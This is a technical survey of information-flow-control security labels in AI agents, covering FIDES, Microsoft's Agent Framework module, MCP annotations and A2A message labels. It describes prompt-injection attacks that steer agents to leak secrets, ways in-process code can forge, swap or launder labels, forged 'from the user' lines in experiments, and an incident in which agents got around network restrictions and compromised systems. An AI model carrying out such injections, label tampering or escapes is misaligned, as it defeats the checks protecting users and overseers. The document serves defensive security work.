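# Protecting AI agents' security labels and provenance records from tampering by the code they govern

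## Security labels in AI agents and how they can be tampered with

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling other programs, or tools. These tools may search a mailbox, run a shell command, or send a message. Ordinary software called the agent loop passes the model the user's request and a description of the tools. The model returns either text for the user or a structured request to call one tool with particular arguments. The loop determines whether to execute the call. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this process until the model produces a final answer.

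A model receives the whole conversation as a single string, including the user's instructions and the text of any emails it reads, so it can mistake a sentence in a stranger's email for an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize some project emails and send the summary to a manager, when one of those emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Models also leak data without an attacker, when they include confidential information in a reply to the wrong person.

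Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or filter its input for them. Both make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can cause anything the agent can do at a user's request. This risk has renewed interest in information-flow control (IFC), which goes back to a lattice model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Under IFC, every piece of data carries a label giving its trustworthiness (integrity) or the people who may read it (confidentiality). Combining data also combines their labels, and a policy check compares the labels with a fixed rule before the agent acts. The check is ordinary code, so the wording of an email can't change its result.

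### Lattices, joins and the check before a tool call

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES on this idea, and their formal model serves as a reference point for much of the later work. Labels form a lattice, meaning a set with an order ⊑ in which any two labels have a least upper bound, their join, written ⊔. One can read a ⊑ b as "b is at least as restrictive as a". The simplest lattice for integrity has two elements, T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. For confidentiality the two elements are L (public) and H (secret), with L ⊑ H. The join picks the more restrictive of the two:

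T ⊔ U = U  L ⊔ H = H

If any input is untrusted, the output is labeled untrusted, and if any input is secret, the output is labeled secret. A full label pairs a trust level with a secrecy level, ranging from (T, L), trusted and public, up to (U, H), untrusted and secret.

Public and secret are too coarse for an office, where the usual question is who may read a given document. The confidentiality half of the label can instead be a set of readers. The order then runs against first intuition: fewer readers means more restrictive, so a smaller set sits higher in the lattice, and the join of two sets is their intersection. (Integrity has a mirror image, a set of possible writers. There the join is the union, since anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the result.)

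Microsoft's example shows the arithmetic at work. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, so that email has the readers {Alex, Priya}. Marco, who has no clearance for the figures yet, has written as well, and that email has the readers {Alex, Marco}. The agent reads both and drafts a reply to Marco. The draft's label is

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

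and since Marco is not in the set, the agent may not send him the draft on its own. This holds even if the draft never mentions sales. Nobody can yet trace precisely which inputs shaped a model's output, so FIDES gives each model response the join of everything the model was shown. Had Priya copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out.

A tool result's label is likewise the join of the call's own label, the labels of its arguments, and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. Before each call, the loop applies a policy, and Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the join of the labels on the call and all its arguments has integrity T. A call that sends data to a set of recipients R may go ahead only if every recipient is in the data's reader set S (R ⊆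 S). The reader rule does not stop prompt injection by itself, as they point out, but it limits the damage because an injected instruction still cannot send data to anyone outside S. *APPA* (2026), a later design, combines labels in the same way, with slightly different notation, by intersecting the reader sets and taking the lower trust level.

A plain agent soon gets stuck under these rules because one outside email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by checking whether a result's label is more restrictive than the current context's. If it is, FIDES stores the result and its label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can process the hidden content, and its output goes into another variable under the joined label. *SPA* (2026) applies the same inheritance rule, for the stated reason that attackers could otherwise use the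 isolated model to make their own text trusted.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, a basic agent running GPT-4o let through 152 injections. FIDES let through 21 with its policy check off and none with it on, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding text therefore stopped many of the attacks, but stopping the last 21 required the check, which relies entirely on the labels. The check also reduced task completion considerably. In the banking suite, the basic agent completed 98.8% of tasks without the check and 37.5% with it, while FIDES completed 52.5% with it.

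Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only explicit flows, where data itself moves from one place to another. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets that influenced it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that this kind of guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, which fairly describes a language model. Labels can also be wrong from the start. For example, FIDES infers an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely.

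### Endorsement and declassification

Strict joins only make labels more restrictive, but people sometimes have good reason to loosen them. Endorsement raises the trust level of data, and declassification allows more people to read it. Both are legitimate when someone with the authority decides on them.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a harmless email that lists ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the agent treats the email as untrusted, but can instead endorse the email once and let the agent work through the list. The researchers chose not to offer blanket declassification because, they argue, whether to release private information depends too much on the situation, which approving individual calls captures better.

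Application code can also have the authority to change labels. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) let an application supply a function that selects approved fields from a confidential report. The function's output gets the label Public, while the original stays Confidential. Shivakumar and colleagues caution that changing a label does not remove secret content, which is true of any relabelling. If the function selects the wrong fields, it releases secret content under a valid Public label.

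Label tampering is changing a security label without authority. The resulting label can look identical to one produced by an authorized change, so to tell them apart, a system has to control who can write labels or keep evidence of who did. A provenance record, which lists where data came from and which steps produced it, can supply that evidence if nobody has altered the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agent runs and found little reporting of records protected so that changes could be detected.

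### The assumption underneath

Everything above depends on the labels being correct when the check reads them. Microsoft says the policy engine relies on "labels that an attacker can't manipulate". The FIDES threat model gives the adversary control over data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, but not over the tools themselves, whose implementations Kolluri and colleagues explicitly trust. That is a reasonable starting assumption for a paper about prompt injection, and the guarantee holds under it.

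Security labels are harder to protect when they are stored in the same program as the code they govern. The FIDES researchers wrapped their tools in functions that attach labels to whatever the tools return, and kept the labelled values in the planner's memory. Microsoft has since built the scheme into the Python package of its Agent Framework, as code that runs before and after each tool call. In a design like this, a label is a value in the memory of a running program. Tool functions, plugins and programs written by the model may all run in that same program, where they share memory with the code that keeps the labels, and Python does not isolate them from it. Shivakumar and colleagues write that their own monitor needs protection from modification, and that they enforce the boundary through the identity of Python objects, which "does not isolate arbitrary Python code".

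*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other groups, sets a different trust boundary. It includes the labels and the machinery that propagates them in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, but generally excludes tools. This seems more realistic, since agents routinely load third-party tools. However, nothing inside a single Python process enforces the boundary between those tools and the trusted computing base.

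### Five kinds of failure

The two emails can illustrate most of what goes wrong.

Forging a label means creating one without authority. Suppose a plugin fetches a public web page and labels the returned text T itself. The text then passes the check as trusted and can steer a consequential action. Forgery does not always require access to memory. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines coding agents that summarise their own long conversations. In some of these agents, text in a file can imitate the marker that opens a user's turn. Once the agent has flattened the conversation into plain text, that text looks the same as something the user typed.

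Code can also change a genuine label in place. Suppose the draft reply to Marco has the reader set {Alex}, and a formatting function with access to the draft adds Marco to the set. Nothing else about the draft changes, but the check now passes.

Dropping removes the label altogether. A helper function joins the two emails into one string and returns it without a label. If the system by default treats unlabelled data as untrusted and unreadable by anyone, the agent stops, which annoys the user. If it treats unlabelled data as harmless, the agent sends the sales figures to Marco.

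In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of deleting and forging security records. Their system attaches provenance to each item in an agent's long-term memory and requires a recorded user confirmation before any high-risk action. When they deleted the provenance of 10% of items, no attack succeeded, because missing fields defaulted to the most restrictive value, but only about 89% of legitimate actions went through. When they instead forged 10% of the confirmations, every legitimate action still worked but about 9% of attacks succeeded, which means the gate let through nearly everything that carried a forged confirmation. Designers of similar systems should worry about forgery more than they do, because it produces no symptom a user would notice, whereas deleted labels visibly block legitimate work if the default is safe.

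In a swapping attack, code attaches a genuine label to data it was not issued for. For example, code could take the label from a lunch menu that everyone in the company may read and attach it to Priya's email. Inspecting the label alone does not reveal the swap, because an authorised component did issue it, so a defence has to protect the link between the label and the content. Shivakumar and colleagues do this by having the agent refer to stored results through handles. The monitor looks up the value and its label together, so the agent cannot submit a private report while pointing to a public summary.

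Laundering passes data through a step after which it no longer carries the restrictive label it should have, without anyone having to alter the label itself. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a web page advises resuming a certain workflow in future monitor setups. The agent condenses its observations into memory and records this advice as a "user workflow memory". In a later task, advice from a stranger's web page looks like the user's own habit. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes provenance loss, where the information about origin disappears, from laundering proper, where the transformed item then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. A trusted intermediary can have the same effect without rewriting the data. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that attack success went back up to 100% when poisoned content took on the trust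 level of the tool that relayed it, and fell to 0% when the content kept the trust level of its original source.

### Malicious code, buggy code and misled models

The same failure can have quite different causes, and a protection that deals with one may be useless against another.

In March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package that connects applications to language models. According to OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), the code stole credentials and opened a back door. Although it targeted credentials rather than labels, the attack shows that a routine update can bring hostile code into an agent's own software, where it can reach labels held in the same process.

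Buggy code can drop or overwrite security labels by accident. Typically, a helper function returns a bare string without its label, and the function's author may never have heard of labels. A safe default, or an error whenever code tries to overwrite a label, catches many of these bugs. Neither does much against an author who knows the mechanism and deliberately tries to bypass it.

A misled model falls between the two. It cannot access the process's memory directly, but the loop lets it choose a tool and its arguments, write a summary into the agent's memory, or write a program for the agent to run. If that program runs in-process, an instruction injected through an email has become in-process code, equivalent to malicious code. Models can also compromise systems without an attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses one such incident, in which OpenAI's agents,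 during internal evaluations with some safeguards off, used a shared package service to get around network restrictions and then compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The paper concludes that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base, much as an operating system treats a hostile process.

### The reference monitor as yardstick

The question of what a check needs in order to withstand the code it governs is older than IFC. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. He complained that designers had assumed a benign environment, so that existing controls could contain accidents but not a malicious user. His panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every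 access by a program to data, devices or other programs with a list of what is authorised. He set three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

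Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it stopped enforcing this limit while the operating system was acting on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it was too large, at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

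Agent designers still use this standard. *Kairos* (2026), for example, adopts all three requirements for a monitor that sits outside the agent's isolated environment. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that a rule written into the prompt can never meet the standard, because it reaches the model in the same input as the data it should control. On that account, moving the check out of the model is necessary but not sufficient.

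The requirements apply to writing labels as well as reading them. A policy check that runs before every tool call does not mediate every access if a plugin can change a label's reader set without being checked. By Anderson's reasoning, that plugin is then part of the security apparatus, and so is every package the process imports. This makes the whole process trusted code, which is far too much for anyone to verify.

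## Labels stored as ordinary fields: the Microsoft Agent Framework

The Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source library for building agents in Python and .NET. In May 2026 its maintainers merged pull request 5331, which added FIDES to the Python core package as an experimental module. FIDES keeps its labels in ordinary fields of Python objects, in the same process as the tools. Microsoft's launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), was published on 20 May and uses an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub as its example.

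### One label, from the tool to the check

The agent has four tools, which let it read an issue (a bug report), read a file in the repository, write a file, and post a public comment. An attacker opens an issue about a failed build on macOS and includes text disguised as a system instruction to read the file that holds the project's secrets and post its contents as a comment.

When the agent reads the issue, the tool returns a `Content` object, the framework's container for a piece of text or other data. Each one has a dictionary named `additional_properties`, where code can store extra information. The tool's author adds an entry there under the key `security_label`, with one string for integrity and one for confidentiality. Integrity is "untrusted" because the project doesn't control who writes issues. Confidentiality is "public" for a public repository and "private" for a private one.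 The issue's title, body and author arrive as one piece of text, so the false instruction gets the same label as the bug report around it.

The label has no more protection than any other dictionary entry. Any Python code that holds the object can reassign the entry, and nothing in the entry shows who wrote it. An immutable label object would solve part of this problem.

The framework then uses the label in two pieces of middleware, code that runs around every tool call. The tracking middleware reads the label on each returned item and joins it with the labels of everything the model has read so far in the run. The three confidentiality levels, from highest to lowest, are `user_identity` (personal data and credentials), private and public. After the agent reads an issue from a public repository, the label of its context is (untrusted, public).

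Before the next call, the policy middleware compares the context label with what the requested tool accepts. A tool's author can declare that the tool does not accept untrusted context, or can cap the confidentiality it accepts. In Microsoft's example the model falls for the instruction and reads the secrets file. The policy allows this, but the file's contents carry the label (trusted, private), so the context label becomes

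(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

The comment tool is capped at public, so the middleware stops the model from posting the secrets. If the attacker had asked for a change to a configuration file instead, the middleware would have refused that too, because the file-writing tool does not accept untrusted context. The developer chooses whether the middleware responds to a blocked call by returning an error to the agent or by asking the user, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block and may override the block.

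Three levels of confidentiality are much coarser than sets of readers. Priya's email with the sales figures would be labeled private. If the mail tool accepts private data, the agent can send the figures to Marco, and if it doesn't, the agent can't even reply to Priya about them. Microsoft supports lists of readers in a separate prototype, a gateway between the agent and its tool servers.

Microsoft's account doesn't make clear whether tools that declare nothing may run in an untrusted context. One setting lists the tools that may, which suggests that all others are blocked. But in the example, the file reader runs in an untrusted context even though the list contains only the issue reader. A developer would do well to test this case before relying on it.

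### The variable store

In that example the model reads the attacker's text, and only the policy check prevents the damage. By default, the module also hides untrusted text from the main model, as the original FIDES agent did. The tracking middleware moves each untrusted tool result into a variable store and gives the main model a reference containing an identifier and the label. The agent can have the tool-free second model summarise the stored text, or it can open the variable directly with an inspection tool, which taints the context. The drawbacks of hiding are that each summary takes another model call and the agent works from summaries instead of the original text.

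The store hides text from the model, but Python code in the same process can access the store like any other object. The references also need protection, because the agent treats each one as standing for a particular text with a particular label. Version 1.26.0 of the Python package, released on 13 November 2026, added authentication for placeholders that stand for a session's hidden content, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's notes.

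### Where a label comes from

In its documentation, Microsoft lists three sources for the label on a tool's output, in order of priority:

1. The tool can attach a label to each item it returns.
2. The tool's declaration can state one integrity level for all its output, in a field named `source_integrity`.
3. If the tool does neither, its output inherits the combined label of its inputs.

In the Agent Framework, a label from the tool replaces the one inherited from the inputs. Microsoft states this explicitly for `source_integrity`, which overrides the usual rule of combining the input labels. This departs from the formal model of Costa and colleagues, in which a result is always at least as restricted as its arguments.

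Letting a tool set the label on its own output can keep useful data from being marked untrusted. Suppose a customer's email contains an order number, and the agent looks up the order in the company's database. Under strict inheritance, the record would be untrusted because the number came from an untrusted email, and the agent could do little with it. The tool's author knows that the record comes from the company's own system and can label it trusted. The email's sender still influenced which record came back, but many developers would accept that.

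The same rule allows laundering by mistake. The author of a translation tool might declare its output trusted because the tool's own code is trustworthy. If the agent then passes the attacker's issue to the tool, the tool returns the same false instruction in another language, labeled as trusted. Microsoft advises developers to use `source_integrity` for tools that fetch data and to leave it off tools that transform data, so that the transformed data inherits its label from the input. This advice is sound, but the module depends on every tool's author following it.

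The stricter setting, in which the module hides untrusted text, relies more heavily on tools labelling their output correctly. If the main model has already read the issue, the context is untrusted and normally stays so for the rest of the run, whatever the translation tool returns. If the issue is hidden in the variable store, the context may still be trusted, and a wrongly labelled translation would enter it as trusted text.

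The priority order lets every tool author endorse data, or mark it as trustworthy. The middleware can't distinguish a considered endorsement from a careless or hostile one. This fits the FIDES threat model, in which tools are trusted, but it means that each newly installed tool adds to the trusted computing base.

### Data without a label

Microsoft has changed the default label for output from tools that developers haven't labelled. When the module launched on 20 May 2026, this output was treated as trusted and public. Microsoft listed this first among the module's limitations and asked users whether untrusted would be a better default. The later documentation, which is undated, gives the default as untrusted and public, and developers can change either part.

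The new default, which Microsoft describes as failing closed, does so for integrity but still fails open for confidentiality. Unlabelled text can no longer steer a tool that refuses untrusted context. But if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the records count as public, and their label doesn't stop the agent from posting them in a comment. Setting the default to `user_identity` would close this gap, but then one forgotten label could block every tool with a lower cap for the rest of the run. Xu and colleagues faced the same trade-off with missing provenance.

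The new default also covers only tool output. According to the same documentation, a content item with no label still counts as trusted and public. Microsoft considers this safe for data that the developer controls, but some content that reaches the model outside tool calls is not under the developer's control. Context providers, for example, are components that add messages to the conversation, possibly from stored memories or documents. Version 1.26.0 lets an application supply its own function to classify these messages. It also treats messages from earlier in a conversation conservatively if they come back without a mark of their origin.

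Microsoft does not state which of two rules takes precedence when a tool declares nothing. By the third rule above, the tool should inherit the label of its inputs. But Microsoft also applies the default integrity to any tool result that has neither its own label nor a declared `source_integrity`. If such a tool summarises trusted text, the summary would be trusted under the inheritance rule but untrusted under the default.

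### Faults found in code review

The published review of pull request 5331 includes four findings about labels or the policy check. The code was still under review, so the findings don't show that anyone could exploit a released version.

The simplest mistake was comparing confidentiality levels alphabetically. Because "private" comes before "public", the code ranked private data as less confidential than public data. The third level, `user_identity`, comes last alphabetically and so was ranked correctly by luck. A test that compared only that level with the other two would have passed. Microsoft's current documentation gives the intended order.

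This mistake is easy to make wherever levels are plain strings, because a string doesn't indicate rank. GitHub's label definitions for its tool server, described in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), also use the strings "public" and "private". They leave enforcement to a separate service, which has to get the order of the levels from somewhere else.

Another finding was that concurrent calls could share thread-local state. Thread-local storage gives each thread its own copy of a variable, so it separates two calls only if they run on different threads. Python agents often run many calls on a single thread, switching between them while one waits for a network reply, and all of those calls share the same copy. This makes thread-local storage unsuitable for a module that tracks what each run has read, and the isolation can fail without any hostile code in the process.

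Reviewers also found that the code dropped metadata when an operation completed normally. Developers tend to test security code for errors and refusals, so a loss during normal operation can be hard to notice. This is a particular hazard when labels are stored as metadata, because any function that rebuilds an object and copies only its text loses the label.

The remaining finding was that fields supplied by a client could override the flag that records a policy violation. Even if the label was correct and the check reached the right result, outside data could overwrite the record of that result. The context label, the outcome of the check and any approval from the user therefore all need the same protection, and in this module they are all values in the same process.

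### Repairs since the launch

The release notes for October and November 2026 contain a series of related fixes. Version 1.20.0, which Releasebot dates to 2 October, made the framework apply security labels to tools discovered on MCP servers before those tools become callable. Otherwise, an agent could call a tool before the middleware has the information it needs.

Several repairs kept state that belonged to one run or configuration from reaching another. Version 1.22.0 isolated FIDES session state in two of the framework's user-interface packages. It also stopped state supplied by a client, or restored from a stored snapshot, from replacing the record of tool approvals. That problem was similar to the review finding about the violation flag, since in both cases outside data could replace a security decision. In version 1.24.0, the maintainers tied each quarantine client, the connection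 to the tool-free second model, to the configuration that owns it.

Version 1.25.0, released on 7 November, made the module fail closed when a tool's policy is invalid or the authority behind a call has changed. Before a tool can use a hidden value from the variable store, the framework has to replace the reference with the actual text. It now does this only after the policy check has approved the call, which keeps the text out of calls that the policy would refuse.

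Much of version 1.26.0 deals with conversations that are stored outside the running process and later resumed. An application may save a conversation itself, or a model provider may keep the history on its own servers and give the application an identifier for it. In both cases, a label held in memory is lost unless code saves it and later matches it to the right text. When the provider keeps the history, the framework may not have access to the text it should be labelling. The new version ties the policy state to a specific history and does not continue if that history is opaque, malformed or only partly archived, or if it has changed.

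The same release raised the minimum version of a supporting Python library so that private markers for replayed messages keep their identity when code copies the messages, a routine operation in Python. Each marker is a unique object, and a program recognises it by checking that it has that exact object. A copying function that creates a new object with identical contents therefore breaks the test.

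The maintainers are finding and closing gaps in the module, which they marked experimental from the start. The gaps show that many parts of an agent framework handle labels or the decisions based on them, including the user interface, the saved history, the approval dialogue and the code that discovers tools. All of these have to work correctly, and together they are far larger than a monitor that could be analysed completely.

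### The case for an in-process module

The designers mainly make the general argument for IFC, that the check does not depend on the model's judgement. If an attacker controls only text and the labels are correct, a module in the agent's own process can provide this independence as well as a separate service can.

Running inside the process also makes the module easy to adopt. A developer attaches one configuration object to the agent, labels the data sources, and states what the sensitive tools accept. The middleware then propagates the labels. Developers can start with a dry run, in which the module tracks labels without blocking anything, and turn on enforcement once there are few enough false alarms. By contrast, to add a server to Microsoft's gateway, developers must write an output schema and a labelling function for each tool, and either write a policy for it or choose a built-in one.

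A tool's author also has information that an outside component may lack. When the issue reader fetches an issue, it has the repository's public or private status, and it can label items in one result differently. A gateway that receives only the finished output has to infer that status from the response or query the server again.

Microsoft does not recommend the module for every agent. It adds little when an agent's inputs all come from one trusted source and its outputs all go to one trusted destination, or when the agent has no privileged tools, so the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

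Besides the treatment of unlabelled tools, Microsoft named three limitations at the launch:

- Labels spread conservatively. Once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.
- Approvals are coarse. The user can allow or reject the call but does not see how the labels combined to cause the block.
- The second model can answer only a single prompt at a time, so it can't work through hidden text over several turns.

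These limitations concern coverage and convenience. None of them deals with a tool, plugin or imported package that alters a label in memory, because the stated threat is malicious text that reaches the model. Microsoft's general safety guidance for the framework makes application developers responsible for securing data flows and configuring tools appropriately. That is workable for a team that writes all its own tools and reviews its dependencies, but much less so for an agent that installs third-party plugins.

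Programs written by the model are a harder case. The framework supports CodeAct agents, in which the model writes a program that calls several tools instead of requesting the calls one by one. Since version 1.21.0, released on 8 October 2026, two of the framework's packages for running such programs have warned developers when their CodeAct tools cannot support FIDES enforcement.

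## Labels declared by the sender: tool annotations, message metadata and text markers

Many agents call tools on remote servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A remote server can't write to the agent's memory, so it can't alter the labels stored there. But the server supplies the data, and if it also supplies the label, the label is only as reliable as the server. A careless or hostile operator can send a stranger's text marked as trusted. The client, the program that runs the agent and calls the server, therefore needs an independent reason to accept the label.

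### Tool annotations in MCP

MCP lets a server describe each of its tools with four optional yes-or-no annotations, which have been in the specification since March 2025. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog reviews what they mean and how clients use them:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client may do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
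| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy data, not just add to it | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true | Treat the output as possibly untrusted |

Many servers ship without annotations, so their tools fall under the defaults, which are set for the worst case. The defaults help only if clients apply them, and clients vary in how strictly they do.

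The annotations describe tools rather than data, but a client can use them to label the data that tools return. Microsoft suggests marking everything from an open-world tool as untrusted, and everything from a tool that requires a login as private. It also suggests always allowing calls to read-only, closed-world tools, and allowing calls to read-only, open-world tools only when all the arguments are public. Developers then don't have to write a labelling function for each tool, but any false annotation carries over into the labels. If a server declares its web search to be read-only and closed-world, the client has no reason to mark the results as untrusted, and it lets the agent put private data in the search terms.

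Because tool annotations can be false, the Model Context Protocol specification defines them all as hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in the protocol's TypeScript library, repeats the warning that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user chooses to install it, so the rule excludes very few servers.

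Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned tool annotations when he reviewed the original proposal. He thought the information would be useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag that might be false. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. Their objection is hard to answer for `readOnlyHint`, which helps a client decide whether to skip a confirmation, because skipping one makes sense only if the hint is true.

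The maintainers answer that hints are useful when the client already trusts the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base its policy on their annotations, for example by approving read-only tools automatically and asking the user before a deletion. A policy engine can also combine annotations with other signals, and block open-world tools once a session has read private data. To guarantee that a tool can't leak data, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox instead of annotations. I think this is a fair defence of annotations, but the client still has to work out which servers to trust.

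The same post suggests judging new proposals by whether the annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract has to be true to be useful, so the maintainers want it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. Labels for information-flow control are contracts by this test, because the policy check gives the wrong answer whenever a label is wrong.

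### SEP-1913 and its status

SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations in MCP, would extend annotations from tools to the data they return. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps while using MCP in production.

Tool annotations don't describe the data a particular call returns or the risk of the session as a whole, both of which the draft tries to capture. A mail search may return a newsletter or a salary letter, and the tool's fixed annotation is the same for both. The risk also depends on what else the agent can do in the session. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, and users often assemble that combination from several servers that each look harmless.

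In November 2025, Morrow summarised the draft in a note in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal for checking a tool before calling it (Morrow, 2025). Under the draft, a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or showing signs of malicious activity, and could attach an attribution giving the data's source. It could also mark individual items in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits. The client would send the markings with later requests. Within a session, sensitivity could rise but never fall, much as a join never makes a label less restrictive.

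These rules keep a restrictive marking from being lost after the server sets it, but they can't help if the server never sets one. Morrow presents the draft as defence in depth that complements tool annotations, a more modest aim than the guarantee FIDES offers under its assumptions.

SEP-1913 has not become part of the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an interest group in April 2026, lists it as a draft. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them. The draft depends on annotations on tool responses, and the charter leaves open whether those belong in the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), for the next version of the specification, released on 28 July 2026, lists neither SEP-1913 nor any new tool annotation. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft opened a pull request, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with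 a first experimental Python library for the proposal.

### Labels in the `_meta` field

MCP messages already have a field, `_meta`, in which clients and servers can store their own extra information. The specification recommends starting each entry's key with the vendor's domain name in reverse, so that two vendors don't pick the same key by accident, but this prefix doesn't prove that the named vendor wrote the entry. Clients and servers also report their own names and versions in `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't verify these and that implementations should not rely on them for security decisions.

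Microsoft and GitHub use `_meta` to carry labels in a prototype. Each tool call and tool result contains a set of labels, each with an expression in JSONPath, a standard syntax for locating parts of structured data. The path `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.content` means the `content` field among the arguments. In Microsoft's example, an agent posts a message to a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labeled (untrusted, public), but the posted content is labeled as trusted and readable only by two named users.

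The sender doesn't have to label every field, because a label passes down to the fields nested inside the labelled one and up to any container without a label. The channel's identifier, for example, takes (untrusted, public) from the call as a whole, while the content keeps its own label. The container `arguments` has labelled nodes both above and below it. Microsoft doesn't specify how those labels combine there, but their join would make `arguments` untrusted and readable by the two users.

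The label on the whole call stays (untrusted, public), because the sender set it explicitly. A check that looked only at this label would treat a message meant for two people as public. Microsoft's sample policy therefore looks up the content's label separately, and works as follows:

1. If the call as a whole is trusted, allow it.
2. Otherwise, ask the server who belongs to the channel, and allow the call if every member may read the content.
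3. Otherwise, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.

An injected instruction makes the context untrusted, so it can't get past the first step and release the content on its own authority.

With this design the client trusts the server for more than labels, because the server can also send each tool's policy, also in `_meta`, and that policy may query the server for facts such as the channel's members. A hostile operator could then supply the label, the policy that uses it and the facts the policy needs. That may be acceptable for GitHub's own server, since GitHub already holds the repositories and is the authority on which are private. It is much less acceptable for a small third-party server that passes on other people's data. If a gateway labels other servers' output, the client has to trust the gateway instead. A signature could show who wrote a label but not whether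 the label is accurate.

Even an honest server's labels depend on debatable choices. GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This treats everyone who can write to a private repository, and everything they paste into it, as trustworthy. If an employee copies a customer's email into a private issue, the server labels the customer's text as trusted.

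Labels in `_meta` are also easy to lose, because older software has to keep working. GitHub's server adds them only if the client's configuration asks for them, and an off-the-shelf client ignores keys it doesn't recognise, so it treats labelled data as unlabelled. The July 2026 specification makes every request self-contained, so a server can't rely on context from an earlier call and the client has to send the current labels each time. In an experimental mode, GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, updates a context label after every tool result and attaches it to the next call, but it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own server.

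### Text labels on messages between agents

An out-of-band label travels separately from the content, where the content's author can't write. An in-band label sits in the same stream as the content, so a reader has to tell the two apart by their form. Whether a label is out-of-band depends on whose tampering is the concern. If Marco sends Alex an email, a label in `_meta` is out-of-band with respect to Marco, who controls only the email. The label doesn't protect against tampering by the mail server, which writes both the label and the message that contains it. If the client copies the label into the prompt for the model to read, the label becomes in-band, because the model receives everything as one string.

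In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) studied how useful such text labels are, using the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for sending tasks between agents. An attacking agent asked a target agent to install a tool and then run it. The tool opened a connection back to the attacker, who could use it to steal a decoy file. Han ran the attack against three agent programs (Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes), each with five Chinese language models.

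The weak label was a single line stating that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label described the sender as a remote agent and the message as untrusted, and told the model not to follow instructions in the message or disclose secrets. It also came with a matching paragraph in the system prompt. In half of the runs, the attacker put a forged line before the request, claiming that the request came directly from the user. The main experiment had 1,200 runs, 20 for each combination of agent, model, label and forgery. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did not refuse the request, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

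| Agent | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | not measured | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

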